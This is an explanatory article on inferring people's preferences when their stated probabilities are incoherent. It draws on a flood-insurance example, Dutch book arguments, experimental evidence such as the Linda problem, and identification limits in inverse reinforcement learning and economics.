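# Inferring human preferences when stated beliefs are probabilistically incoherent

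## What are incoherent beliefs, and why do they matter for inferring preferences?

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they choose. Economists do it to predict how people will respond to a new tax or product, and computer scientists do it so that machines can act on people's behalf. Choices depend on beliefs as well as wants, so inferring preferences requires knowing what the person believed at the time. One way to find out is to ask the person for probabilities, but a person's answers often contradict one another. Statisticians and philosophers call a set of probabilities incoherent when no single probability distribution could produce all of them.

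### A homeowner's three answers

Suppose a homeowner's house can flood only if the river bursts its banks or heavy rain overwhelms the drains. The two cannot both happen in the same year. When an interviewer asks about the coming year, she puts the chance of a river flood at 0.12, of a rain flood at 0.18 and of any flood at 0.22. She also says she would pay at most $330 for a year's insurance against the whole loss.

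The unknown is L, the harm a flood would do her, measured in dollars. It includes the cost of repairs and whatever she would pay to avoid weeks in a hotel and ruined photographs, so a builder's invoice would not be enough to determine L. Economists call a number for how much a person values an outcome its utility, and machine-learning researchers usually call it reward. Here a dry year has utility 0 and a flood has utility −L.

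Getting from $330 to L takes a theory of choice. The standard one is expected utility: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results, and assume that the person picks the option with the highest total. If p is her probability of a flood, going without cover has an expected utility of p × (−L) + (1 − p) × 0, which is −pL. Buying cover at price c costs her c whatever the weather does. She is indifferent when c equals pL, and since her limit is $330, p × L = 330. (This assumes that she values money linearly, each further dollar being worth as much to her as the last. A homeowner who dislikes risk would pay more than pL, and the same $330 would then point to a smaller loss.)

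That leaves p, which she has given directly as 0.22, so L is 330 / 0.22, or $1,500. But she has also given the chances of the only two ways a flood can happen, and they add up to 0.30, which makes L 330 / 0.30, or $1,100. Both calculations assume that she based her price on the probabilities she stated. If she was acting on a probability of 0.10 instead, L is $3,300.

The $400 difference between the two face-value answers can change a decision. Suppose a flood is certain to arrive tonight unless somebody spends $1,300 of her money on pumps. Because the flood is otherwise certain, the decision doesn't depend on a probability estimate. The pumps are worth buying if L is $1,500 but not if it is $1,100.

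### The rule she breaks

Probability here means degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident a person is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists the usual three rules of probability. No probability is negative. Anything that must be true has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The homeowner breaks only the last rule, which is called additivity.

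Her three answers are incoherent only when taken together, since any two of them are consistent with some value for the third. Chances of 0.12 for the river and 0.18 for rain are consistent with 0.30 for any flood. Chances of 0.12 for the river and 0.22 for any flood are consistent with 0.10 for rain, and chances of 0.18 for rain and 0.22 for any flood are consistent with 0.04 for the river.

Incoherent beliefs also cause a problem for the theory of choice. Suppose L is $1,500, and an insurer offers her "flood cover". At her probability of 0.22, she values it at $330. Then the insurer describes the same policy as river cover plus rain cover, and she values the parts at $180 and $270, or $450 in all. Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher, pointed out in 1926 that such a person could choose differently when the same options were merely presented in another way, and he thought this absurd.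 It also makes L harder to infer, because a researcher can't get a definite prediction about her from expected utility without first deciding which description she was thinking of.

### False, imprecise and incoherent beliefs

A belief can be false without being incoherent. Suppose local records put the chance of a river flood at 0.05 and of a rain flood at 0.06, so 0.11 for any flood. A neighbour who says 0.12, 0.18 and 0.30 is wrong about all three, but his beliefs are coherent because the first two add up to the third. If he too would pay $330, a researcher who knows his beliefs can infer a loss of $1,100, while one who assumes he believes the records will infer $3,000.

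In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) warns economists against confusing coherence with correctness. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, the usual justification for expected utility, imply that a person's probabilities are coherent but don't otherwise restrict them, so the probabilities can still be wrong. Incoherent probabilities, however, can't all be correct. Since no distribution fits the homeowner's three numbers, at least one of them must be wrong, whatever the true chances are.

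Much of the machine-learning work on mistaken beliefs is about people like the neighbour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) represents a person's beliefs as a probability distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule, so the beliefs in its model can be false but never incoherent. In one example, a diner takes a roundabout route to a vegetarian cafe on a day when a noodle shop is closed. The detour is evidence that she likes noodles if she believed the shop was open, because she may have been heading there, but it is no evidence either way if she knew the shop was closed.

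*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) is also about false beliefs. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains an AI system on people's judgements of which behaviour is better. When those people are mistaken about what the system can do, their stated preferences shift, and training can produce a worse system. Neither result carries over to the homeowner without further argument, because her beliefs don't provide a single distribution to put into the model.

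An imprecise belief, by contrast, is a range of probabilities rather than a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes the usual model as a committee in which each member holds a complete, coherent set of probabilities, and the person's belief is the whole committee's spread of opinion. Suppose a second neighbour puts the probability of a river flood at 0.12 and of a rain flood somewhere between 0.10 and 0.18. His probability of any flood runs from 0.22 to 0.30, and a $330 limit would put his loss between $1,100 and $1,500.

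The homeowner gave three exact numbers, and no coherent probability function can match all three. Treating her beliefs as imprecise, with her two figures as the ends of a range, adds an assumption about her.

People also disagree about what real ranges are. Bruno de Finetti, the mathematician who did most to develop the idea of probability as personal belief, thought they were mainly a sign of unfinished measurement. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, report a comparison he and Savage made. Someone who knows only the longest and shortest sides of a triangle can say only that its area lies between two limits, yet the triangle has a definite area. If the homeowner is like the triangle, she has one probability of a flood behind her answers, and better questions would uncover it. Otherwise, there may be no single probability to uncover, and several methods for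 handling her answers lose their justification.

### The betting argument for coherence

The classic reason for wanting probabilities to be coherent is that incoherent ones can lose a person money. Ramsey remarked in passing that a cunning bettor could make a book against anyone who broke the laws of probability, meaning a set of bets on which the person loses overall however things turn out. De Finetti built a definition on the same idea in 1931. In a passage that Maggis (2023) translates in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions*, de Finetti imagines a bookmaker who must name a price for each event and then accept any bet at that price, on either side. She must be willing to take either side because the terms on which a person accepts one particular bet may reflect love or fear of risk more than confidence in the event. A bookmaker who does not know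 which side she will take has less room to let her attitude to risk affect the price.

If the homeowner is in this position and each ticket pays $100, she must trade the river ticket at $12, the rain ticket at $18 and the any-flood ticket at $22, based on her own numbers. A bettor sells her the river and rain tickets and buys the any-flood ticket from her.

| What happens | River ticket, bought at $12 | Rain ticket, bought at $18 | Any-flood ticket, sold at $22 | Her total |
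|---|---|---|---|---|
| River flood | +$88 | −$18 | −$78 | −$8 |
| Rain flood | −$12 | +$82 | −$78 | −$8 |
| No flood | −$12 | −$18 | +$22 | −$8 |

She loses $8 in every case. De Finetti called a bookmaker coherent if no combination of bets guarantees her a loss, and he showed that the coherent bookmakers are exactly those whose prices obey the rules of probability. The table shows how a bettor exploits a failure of additivity. Conversely, if all the prices come from one probability distribution, every bet has an expected value of zero under that distribution. Any combination of bets then has an expected value of zero too, so it cannot lose money in every outcome.

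Philosophers have raised several objections to the step from "could lose money" to "is irrational". The homeowner can refuse to bet. A bettor who made the same three trades in reverse would give her a certain $8, so incoherence exposes her to sure gains as well as sure losses. The argument also assumes that a bundle of bets is worth the sum of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus. He might risk $2 on either of two bets but refuse to take both. According to the same entry, a more modest conclusion survives. Given some idealised assumptions about how beliefs guide the valuing of options, an incoherent person will rate each of a set of bets as fair when together they guarantee a loss. That is a defect in how she evaluates things, whether or not she ever loses money.

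For preference inference, the argument has a more serious limit, which would remain even if every philosophical objection failed. The $8 comes from the gap between 0.30 and 0.22, which doesn't show which number is wrong. Raising the any-flood figure to 0.30 removes the sure loss and puts L at $1,100. Lowering the rain figure to 0.10, or the river figure to 0.04, also removes it but puts L at $1,500. Changing all three, to 0.10 for rain, 0.15 for river and 0.25 for any flood, removes it and puts L at $1,320. The bettor can collect the $8 without knowing where the mistake is, but someone trying to infer what a flood would mean to her needs to know.

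### Who needs the beliefs, and what for

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function, a score for each situation and action, from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and the machine learns by trial and error how to score well. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines the reverse task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This is useful because reward functions are hard to write down. Many people can demonstrate how to scramble an egg well, for example, but nobody has a formula for it. Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what they believe is the largest published application, in which a Google Maps team learned travellers' route preferences from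 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Structural estimation is the economists' counterpart. It fits a model of how people decide, including their preferences, whereas simpler statistics only summarise what they did. Economists usually use it to predict the effects of an untried policy. Denmark, for instance, has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that its records contain little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated Danish drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate the effects of other rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol could leave most Danes better off.

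Rawat and Rust show that the two fields use nearly the same mathematics. In both, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of each situation that might follow, weighted by the probability the person assigns to it. In the flood example, the action is going without cover, the situation that might follow is a flood, and the weighted value is −pL. The $330 determines only the product of the belief, p, and the preference, L.

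The product of p and L is enough for some purposes. A program that only imitates the homeowner can buy cover at $320 and turn it down at $340 without separating p from L, and an economist can predict the effect of a small discount in the same way. But the economist needs L by itself when the homeowner's beliefs change or no longer matter, such as when predicting what she will do after the council publishes a flood map, or working out what a flood wall is worth to her.

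Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want and act on it. *The Value Learning Problem* presents it as a response to the danger that a very capable machine will do what its programmers wrote and not what they meant. *What is ambitious value learning?* contrasts it with imitation, since a system that copies people can at best match them, while one that has learned what they care about could serve them better than they could serve themselves. An assistant with better flood forecasts than a homeowner's should use its own probability of a flood, p. But it can learn how bad a flood would be for her, L, only from her, and to infer L from her choices it has to know what her p was.

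All three enterprises normally assume that people pursue their goals fairly effectively. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes this assumption in IRL, and Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, call it a big limitation. They study people who choose badly at first and improve with experience, and prove that an observer can still learn the reward function in some such settings but that no guarantee is possible in others. Their work relaxes the assumption that people choose well from the start, but it does not address contradictory reports.

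Economists have mostly assumed that people know the true probabilities. Manski considers this "hopelessly optimistic" as a general rule, since ordinary people trying to learn the odds face the same difficulties as the economists studying them. Because choices alone are usually compatible with many combinations of beliefs and preferences, he proposes asking people for their probabilities, as surveys have increasingly done since the early 1990s for job loss, crime, income and death. That would work well for the coherent neighbour, but the homeowner's answers leave a researcher with more than one belief to choose from. Surveys and experiments suggest that many other people also give incoherent answers.

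### The possible responses

A researcher can treat the mismatch as report noise, meaning random error around a coherent belief the person really holds, and try to average it out. The researcher can instead use a noisy-rational model, in which people choose better options more often but not always, and hope that mistaken beliefs will look like any other source of imperfect choice. Another method is to adjust the three reports until they agree and take p from the adjusted set. A more cautious approach is to calculate the range of losses allowed by her answers and some weaker assumptions, instead of picking one value. If she has a known bias, such as giving the parts of an event more total probability than the whole, modeling that bias might recover the belief behind her $330. Finally, the researcher can drop the assumption that her beliefs are probabilities and look for choices that reveal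 L without it.

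## How often do people's stated probabilities break the rules?

The homeowner gave two kinds of flood a larger total probability than flooding as a whole. Many people make errors like hers. Experimenters have found that between about a third and nearly all of their subjects break the laws of probability, depending on the rule, the wording and the people. Surveys of the general public provide more evidence about how loosely people use a scale from 0 to 100 than about outright contradictions.

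### Combinations that seem likelier than their parts

Under the conjunction rule, the probability of A and B together is never greater than the probability of A. A flood together with a power cut, for example, can't be more probable than a flood, since every year that has both has a flood. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people follow this rule with a sketch of an invented woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option. Tversky and Kahneman named this error the conjunction fallacy and attributed it to resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like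 a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the description fit her better, even though the description becomes less probable.

When "bank teller" appears next to "bank teller and active in the feminist movement", students may take it to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. A student who reads it that way has broken no rule. The student's probabilities could then be coherent, but a researcher using them to infer preferences could attach one of them to the wrong event. Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions of the question, partly to test this reading.

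| Form of the question | People asked | Share making the error |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| Rate each, with "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" added to "bank teller" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for an imagined $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
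| Rate each statement on a nine-point scale | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

The fall from 82% to 57% suggests that wording explains some of the errors, though more than half the students still made one when the question spelled out that feminists counted. (Even that version isn't clean. "Whether or not" may itself hint that Linda leans towards feminism, and students who saw only one of the statements did rate the longer wording as more probable than the plain one.)

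The same paper's results for physicians are harder to attribute to a misreading of the task. In that study, 103 internists ranked possible symptoms by how likely they were for patients such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91% of them ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one, such as partial paralysis with shortness of breath, above the unusual symptom alone. Afterwards, 60 of the 62 who answered a question about how they had read the task said they had taken each symptom to be one of several the patient had.

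Some psychologists are unconvinced, arguing that people work out what "probable" means from the conversation and that in ordinary English it can mean something closer to "plausible". They also point out that the error is much rarer when the question is about counts, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman knew of this effect but took it as a sign that counts make it easier to see that one group is part of another.

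An experiment with marbles leaves much less room for a conversational reading. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) had 29 students learn the proportions of solid and striped marbles in five boxes by watching repeated draws. The students then judged, with a possible bonus for accuracy, the chance of drawing, say, a solid marble from the black box, and the chance of drawing that marble and also a striped one from the red box. Of their judgements of combined draws, 49% broke the conjunction rule. After a second round of watching draws, the students were better at telling likely combinations from unlikely ones, but they still broke the rule 50% of the time.

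Error rates are similar for real events with uncertain outcomes. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked Americans how likely Biden or Trump was to win particular states, alone and in combination. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) reanalysed the answers of 553 of these people, who had each made 78 judgements on a slider. They found conjunction errors in 58.5% of the judgements that allowed one. In 57.5% of "either-or" judgements, they found the mirror-image error, where a person rates winning Ohio or Michigan, for example, as less likely than winning Ohio.

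Rating a combination above either of its two parts counted as a conjunction error, even if the difference was a single point on the slider. A person who moved the slider at random would make this error two times in three, because the combination would get the lowest of the three ratings only one time in three. The 58.5% error rate is not far from that, whereas 85% on a choice between two options is far above the 50% expected from guessing.

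### Parts that add up to more than the whole

The homeowner's error, giving the parts of an event a larger total probability than the whole, is called subadditivity. In the classic account, *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so unpacking "a flood" into "a river flood or a rain flood" raises its judged probability by bringing more possibilities to mind. In their experiments, the probabilities people gave to an event and its opposite added up to 1, but those they gave to three or more mutually exclusive possibilities usually added up to more than 1.

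Tversky and Koehler asked 196 Stanford undergraduates to write down the last digit of their telephone number and then estimate the percentage of married American couples with exactly that many children. They offered $10 to each of the three most accurate students. A couple can't have two different numbers of children, so the estimates for the ten digits should have added up to no more than 100%, but the group means added up to 199% and the medians to 180%.

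No student in that study was personally incoherent, because each gave only one number. The Linda experiments give some reason to doubt that they would have noticed the problem if they had judged all ten. Tversky and Kahneman had people rank a list of statements about Linda, and the rankings did not consistently differ between lists that contained both "bank teller" and the combination and lists that contained only one of them.

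The election survey shows the same excess within individuals. For two states, there are four possible combinations of winners (Trump takes both, Biden takes both, or they take one each in either order), and their probabilities should add up to 1. Imannezhad and colleagues found that people's totals differed from 1 by an average of 1.25. A total can't fall short of 1 by more than 1, so some totals must have been above 2.

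Macchi, Osherson and Krantz described the opposite pattern, superadditivity, in 1999. When they asked very hard general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, people gave the two answers probabilities that added up to less than 1. A likely reason is that someone who knows almost nothing in favour of either answer finds both of them weak when judging them one at a time. This contradicts the claim that an event and its opposite are safe from error. So do the election answers, in which the chances of Trump and Biden winning the same state missed a total of 1 by 0.25 on average, even though people judged them in the same block of questions. (That average ignores the direction of the miss, so it could include totals on both sides of 1.)

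Because superadditivity also occurs, a researcher inferring preferences can't assume that people always inflate the probabilities of the parts. The direction of the error depends on how many possibilities the question lists and how much the person knows about them.

### What surveys can and can't show

To measure beliefs about a continuous quantity, such as the future value of an investment, economists usually ask for the chance that it will exceed each of several thresholds. Coherent answers must be monotonic, so the chance that an investment will be worth over $1,000 can't be larger than the chance that it will be worth over $900. Survival questions have the same structure, since nobody can live to 85 without living to 75.

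Survey records can be misleading about how often people break this rule on their own. In the Survey of Economic Expectations, an American survey of the 1990s and early 2000s, the interviewer told respondents when a later answer was higher than an earlier one and so kept the recorded answers in order. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) describes this practice. A low rate of violations in such data would therefore be weak evidence of how people would have answered without the prompting. The US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans over 50, asks about both stock-market thresholds and survival to different ages. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) tabulates those answers one question at a time, which is the right way to study rounding but doesn't show whether one person's answers conflict.

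Gouret found another way to catch contradictions. Before the threshold questions, interviewers had asked for the lowest and highest values that $1,000 in a mutual fund might reach in the next year. Someone who answered $600 and $1,100 would then be asked the chance that the investment would be worth over $500. Their earlier answers imply that this is practically certain, so an answer of 50% makes no sense. Because "lowest" and "highest" are vague, Gouret made only weak assumptions about what people meant by them. Even so, in three rounds of the survey between 1999 and 2001, at least 65% of the answers of 50% at the first threshold carried no information.

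Answers of 50% are a problem because they are so common. In the Health and Retirement Study between 2002 and 2014, Giustinelli and colleagues counted 50s in 33.5% of responses about whether the stock market would rise over the next year and in 21.9% of responses about living to 75. Only 5.3% of responses about the chance of leaving any inheritance were 50s, and three-quarters of people said either 0 or 100.

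People may say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. Gouret's result fits this explanation, but some evidence goes against it. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, asked 1,255 people in the 2016 round of the same study for their chance of developing dementia, and then whether the number was exact. Anyone who had rounded could give a more exact figure or a range. If 50 meant "no idea", the people who said it should have been especially likely to switch to a range, and to a wide one. But 47.6% of them gave a range as their final answer, compared with 46.5% of the whole sample, and their ranges were no wider than other people's.

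Both results may be right. Gouret compared an answer with something else the same person had said, while Giustinelli and colleagues relied on people's own descriptions of what they meant, and a person can sincerely call a 50 exact without having thought about it much. The topics also differ, and most people have probably spent more time thinking about their memory than about the distribution of mutual-fund returns.

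In the dementia study, nearly half of the sample held imprecise probabilities, meaning a range rather than a single number. The median range was 20 points wide, and for a tenth of this group it was 80 points or more. Among the 49.2% who settled on a single number, 30% said they had rounded their first answer. Only about a third of the sample (34.8%) gave an exact number that they had not rounded.

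Giustinelli and colleagues report that a sizeable proportion of the people who gave a range had first given a number outside it. For example, someone might say 50 percent and then give a range of 20 to 40 percent. An ordinary survey would miss this inconsistency because it would record only the first answer.

Rounding is also a stable habit. The 2018 paper sorted people by the least rounded answer they gave to a common set of 12 questions, from those who used only 0 and 100 to those who used numbers like 37. Of the people surveyed in both 2002 and 2014, 78% stayed in the same category or moved to a neighbouring one. About half of respondents rounded less near the ends of the scale than in the middle, so a report of 3% can probably be taken more literally than a report of 40%.

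### Who makes these errors, and does the format matter?

Training in statistics helps, but only when the structure of the problem is easy to see. The graduate students in the table above did much better than the undergraduates. But when Tversky and Kahneman placed the two statements in a list of eight, 85% of the doctoral students in decision science ranked the combination above "bank teller", about the same as the 89% of undergraduates with no statistics training. Many people seem to know the rules without noticing when they apply. In *The Public's Probabilistic Numeracy*, Hertwig, Zangerl and colleagues (2008) found a similar gap in a representative sample of 1,000 Swiss citizens, most of whom reasoned correctly about pure probability problems but went wrong when the problems resembled real situations.

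In the surveys, people with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests round less. In the rounding data, people in their fifties and those over 80 round more than those in between. More educated respondents in the dementia study were less likely to round but more likely to give a range, so a precise answer is not a reliable sign of a sophisticated respondent. These findings are about rounding and vagueness, and don't directly show that educated people contradict themselves less.

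In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to type in a percentage, click on a line running from 0% to 100%, or click on a line that then magnified the area around their answer. Both lines reduced the number of 50s, 0s and 100s, especially among people with lower numeracy (skill with numbers and probabilities). To check whether the lines merely spread meaningless answers along the scale, Bruine de Bruin and Carman looked at whether the answers still correlated with people's health and behaviour. Answers given on the lines correlated with these as well as typed answers did, or slightly better.

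Answers that look better can still be incoherent. The election respondents used a slider and still made errors in more than half of their judgements about combinations. Asking for counts instead of probabilities seems to improve coherence more. It reduces subadditivity, according to *Support Theory*, and also reduces the conjunction fallacy. Reducing the load on memory seems to help too. In a second marble experiment, people overestimated the combined probabilities less when Nilsson and colleagues reminded them of the separate ones.

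### Are coherent people more accurate?

If people with more coherent probabilities are also more accurate, a researcher who knows nothing about the true chance of a flood could still use coherence to decide whose answers to trust. There is a theoretical reason to expect this link, because under reasonable ways of scoring accuracy, every incoherent set of probabilities has a coherent alternative that scores better however events turn out. But a person might not move to that alternative if she made her answers coherent, and the neighbour in the flood example shows that perfectly coherent beliefs can be far from the truth.

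Earlier studies mostly failed to find a link between coherence and accuracy in practice. Among 125 economists judging risks related to prostate cancer, the correlation was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, suspected that such studies were too weak to detect the link. They asked 45 people who had never played poker, 37 occasional players and 186 experts how often various three-card deals would come up in 1,000 tries. Each set of three deals covered every possibility, so incoherence was the distance between 1,000 and the total of a person's estimates for the set.

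Zhu and colleagues measured coherence on one set of answers and accuracy on another, because perfectly accurate answers are always coherent and using the same answers for both would have produced a link automatically. Of the 30 comparisons in each group, 25 were significantly positive for the novices, 16 for the occasional players and 27 for the experts, and none were significantly negative. The experts were also more coherent and more accurate than the other two groups. Poker knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause of the link, since it appeared among novices and people did equally well on a disguised version of the task with coloured balls. Zhu and colleagues suspect that coherence and accuracy both depend on mental capacity or effort.

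This is good evidence for trusting coherent answers about card deals, where the true probabilities are fixed and known. It is weaker evidence for trusting them about floods or dementia, where people differ in what they have heard as well as in how carefully they think. Zhu and colleagues simulated the economists' study and estimated that it had only a 21% chance of detecting a real link, so its null result is weak evidence either way.

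### Rounding, random error and bias

Rounding can make coherent beliefs look incoherent. If a woman believes that the chance of a river flood is 0.13, of a rain flood 0.13 and of any flood 0.26, and she rounds to the nearest 5 percentage points, she will say 0.15, 0.15 and 0.25. The parts will then exceed the whole by 0.05. Three answers rounded to the nearest 10 points could disagree by as much as 0.10. Rounding may therefore explain many small failures of additivity in surveys. But if a person rounds two answers in the same way, the smaller can become equal to the larger but can't exceed it, so rounding by itself doesn't explain the conjunction fallacy. It also doesn't explain the number-of-children study, where rounding to the nearest 10 points could have added at most 50 points across the ten groups, but the actual excess was 99.

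Random error can reverse the order of two answers, and it could plausibly explain many of the errors in the marble and election studies, where the rates were below the two-thirds that guessing would give. It could also explain why 56% of students bet on the wrong statement about Linda, since in a group of 60 that is hardly different from tossing a coin. It can't easily explain the rates of 85% among 142 students or 91% among physicians, because error that is equally likely to push an answer up or down should lead people to put the combination above its part no more than half the time. Such errors should also cancel out in an average, but in the estimates from the children study they didn't.

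If random slips caused the conjunction errors in the marble experiment, the students whose answers varied most when they were asked the same question twice should have made the most errors. Nilsson and colleagues found no correlation, although with fewer than 30 students they could have missed a moderate one. The students also overestimated combined probabilities by 0.17 to 0.18 on average, which again looks like a bias in one direction. But random error could also produce overestimates, because an answer near zero has more room to go up than down, and some models of noisy judgement build on that idea.

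The Linda and physician results and the children totals therefore look systematic, meaning that people asked the same question would mostly err in the same direction. The homeowner's error is harder to classify. Rounding probably doesn't explain it, because her answers of 12, 18 and 22 aren't round numbers, and rounding to the nearest whole point could have created a gap of only 1 point, not 8. The gap is in the direction that subadditivity predicts, but a single slip could also have produced it. Asking her again a few weeks later would help to distinguish these explanations, because random error would change the size of the gap and sometimes reverse it, while a habit of inflating the parts would produce it each time.

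## Can preferences be inferred from choices alone?

The homeowner's choices alone don't show how bad a flood would be for her, so a researcher can't rely on them and ignore her contradictory reports. Her $330 limit shows only that p × L = 330, where p is the probability she acts on and L is the harm from a flood. More prices of the same kind don't separate p from L. For example, if she would pay at most $165 for cover against half the loss, then p × L/2 = 165, which is the same equation.

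We can infer a little more from separate prices for the two kinds of flood. Suppose she would pay $180 for river cover, $270 for rain cover and $330 for flood cover. If both kinds of flood would do her the same harm, she is treating a rain flood as 1.5 times as likely as a river flood. But halving all her probabilities and doubling L would not change any of the prices. Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data, together with the researcher's assumptions, would narrow it to one value, so these prices do not identify L.

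### Using bets to find the beliefs

A bet with a fixed prize seems to solve the problem. If the homeowner would pay at most $22 for a ticket that pays $100 after a flood, then p × 100 = 22, so p is 0.22 and L is $1,500. Savage's 1954 theory relies on such comparisons. He proved that if a person's preferences among actions obey his axioms, those preferences fit expected utility with exactly one probability distribution.

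That uniqueness also requires the utility of an outcome to be the same in every state of the world (here, flood or no flood). A flood could easily violate this condition, because $100 may be worth more to the homeowner when she is paying for a hotel. The table compares two accounts of her, with values in today's dollars.

| | Money worth the same in both states | Money worth more after a flood |
|---|---|---|
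| Her probability of a flood | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Value to her of $1 after a flood | $1 | $2 |
| Value to her of $1 in a dry year | $1 | $0.88 |
| Most she would pay for a ticket worth $100 after a flood | $22 | $22 |
| Most she would pay for a ticket worth $100 in a dry year | $78 | $78 |
| Most she would pay for full cover | $330 | $330 |
| Harm of a flood, L | $1,500 | $3,000 |

The two accounts agree about every bet on a flood, so such bets can't distinguish them. Savage's theorem picks out the first column only because it is restricted to utilities that don't change with the state. This restriction is convenient for representing her choices, but it isn't evidence that her degree of belief is 0.22. If a flood is certain without pumps and the pumps cost $2,000, they are worth buying in the second column but not in the first.

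Choices don't show that a person's beliefs are probabilities. *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses variants of expected utility that determine the same preferences but describe different psychologies, including some with beliefs that don't add up as probabilities should. For example, someone might believe in a flood to degree 0.0484 and in a dry year to degree 0.6084, but weigh the outcomes by the square roots of these numbers. The square roots are 0.22 and 0.78, so she would choose exactly as a coherent person with those beliefs would. Nobody is likely to think this way, but her choices alone couldn't rule it out.

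### Choices made over time

Economists and computer scientists often have long records of choices, such as years of job moves or thousands of car journeys. These records contain more data than one insurance price, but they also involve more unknowns. The unknowns are the person's reward for each action in each situation, the probability they give to each situation that might follow, and their discount factor, which measures how much less they value later rewards.

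Rawat and Rust count 1 + S(A − 1) + S²A unknowns in a problem with S situations and A actions in each. Knowing exactly how often the person takes each action in each situation gives only S(A − 1) numbers. With ten situations and two actions, there are 211 unknowns and only ten numbers to infer them from. Coherent beliefs would remove 20 of the unknowns, because the probabilities of what might follow each action in each situation would have to add up to 1, but all 211 remain if the person's beliefs are incoherent.

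Researchers usually remove most of the unknowns by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's probabilities match the true ones. They can then estimate those probabilities from how often events happened. For the homeowner, the local flood records give an L of $3,000. The assumption also rules out incoherence, because the true probabilities are always coherent.

Some newer IRL methods, called model-free, skip estimating these probabilities and learn directly from records of what followed each action. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods also depend on rational expectations, because they use the recorded events in place of whatever the person expected.

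Economists who assume rational expectations still have to decide what information people use. Manski compares studies of how students choose their education. Richard Freeman assumed in 1971 that a student choosing a subject expects the average income of earlier students who chose it, whatever the student's own ability. Willis and Rosen assumed in 1979 that students know how incomes depend on ability. Manski showed that if students ignore ability when forming expectations, a researcher who assumes they consider it may wrongly conclude that students don't care what schooling will earn them.

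### Different rewards behind the same behaviour

A researcher who knows exactly what a person believes can still be wrong about that person's rewards. Suppose a flood would cost the homeowner L = $1,500, and she can put up a barrier each autumn for $100, which lowers her probability of a flood from 0.22 to 0.10. Her expected cost is $100 + 0.10 × $1,500 = $250 with the barrier and 0.22 × $1,500 = $330 without it, so she puts it up.

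Another account fits equally well. Perhaps she doesn't mind floods at all, but dislikes leaving the house unprotected as much as losing $330 and dislikes putting up the barrier as much as losing $250. She would still prefer the barrier by the same $80. If the council built a wall that made flooding impossible, the first account predicts that she would stop using the barrier, and the second that she would keep using it.

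The second account moves the harm of a flood back to the choice that comes before it. Computer scientists call this reward shaping. It assigns an arbitrary number h to each situation, then adds to each reward the discounted expected h of the next situation and subtracts the h of the current one. In the example, h is −1,500 for a flood and 0 for everything else, and one year is short enough to ignore discounting. These terms cancel out over time, so behaviour stays the same. But the expected h is calculated from the original probabilities, so the terms no longer cancel when a flood wall changes those probabilities.

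A common remedy is to assume that one action in each situation has a known reward. For instance, assuming that an unprotected house does the homeowner no harm unless it floods rules out the second account. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still predict badly in a new environment. However, some predictions don't need the assumption. According to *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), a quantity that depends on the rewards can be identified if it is the same for every reward that fits the choices. For example, both accounts of the homeowner predict that she would give up the barrier if its price rose above $180.

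### When the person may be irrational

These difficulties arise even if a person chooses well given her beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns rewards into actions. The planner contains all of a person's reasoning, including her mistakes and biases, so incoherent beliefs would be part of it.

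"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The proof takes one line: for any behaviour, there is a planner (a rule that turns rewards into behaviour) that produces it whatever the reward. More observation wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

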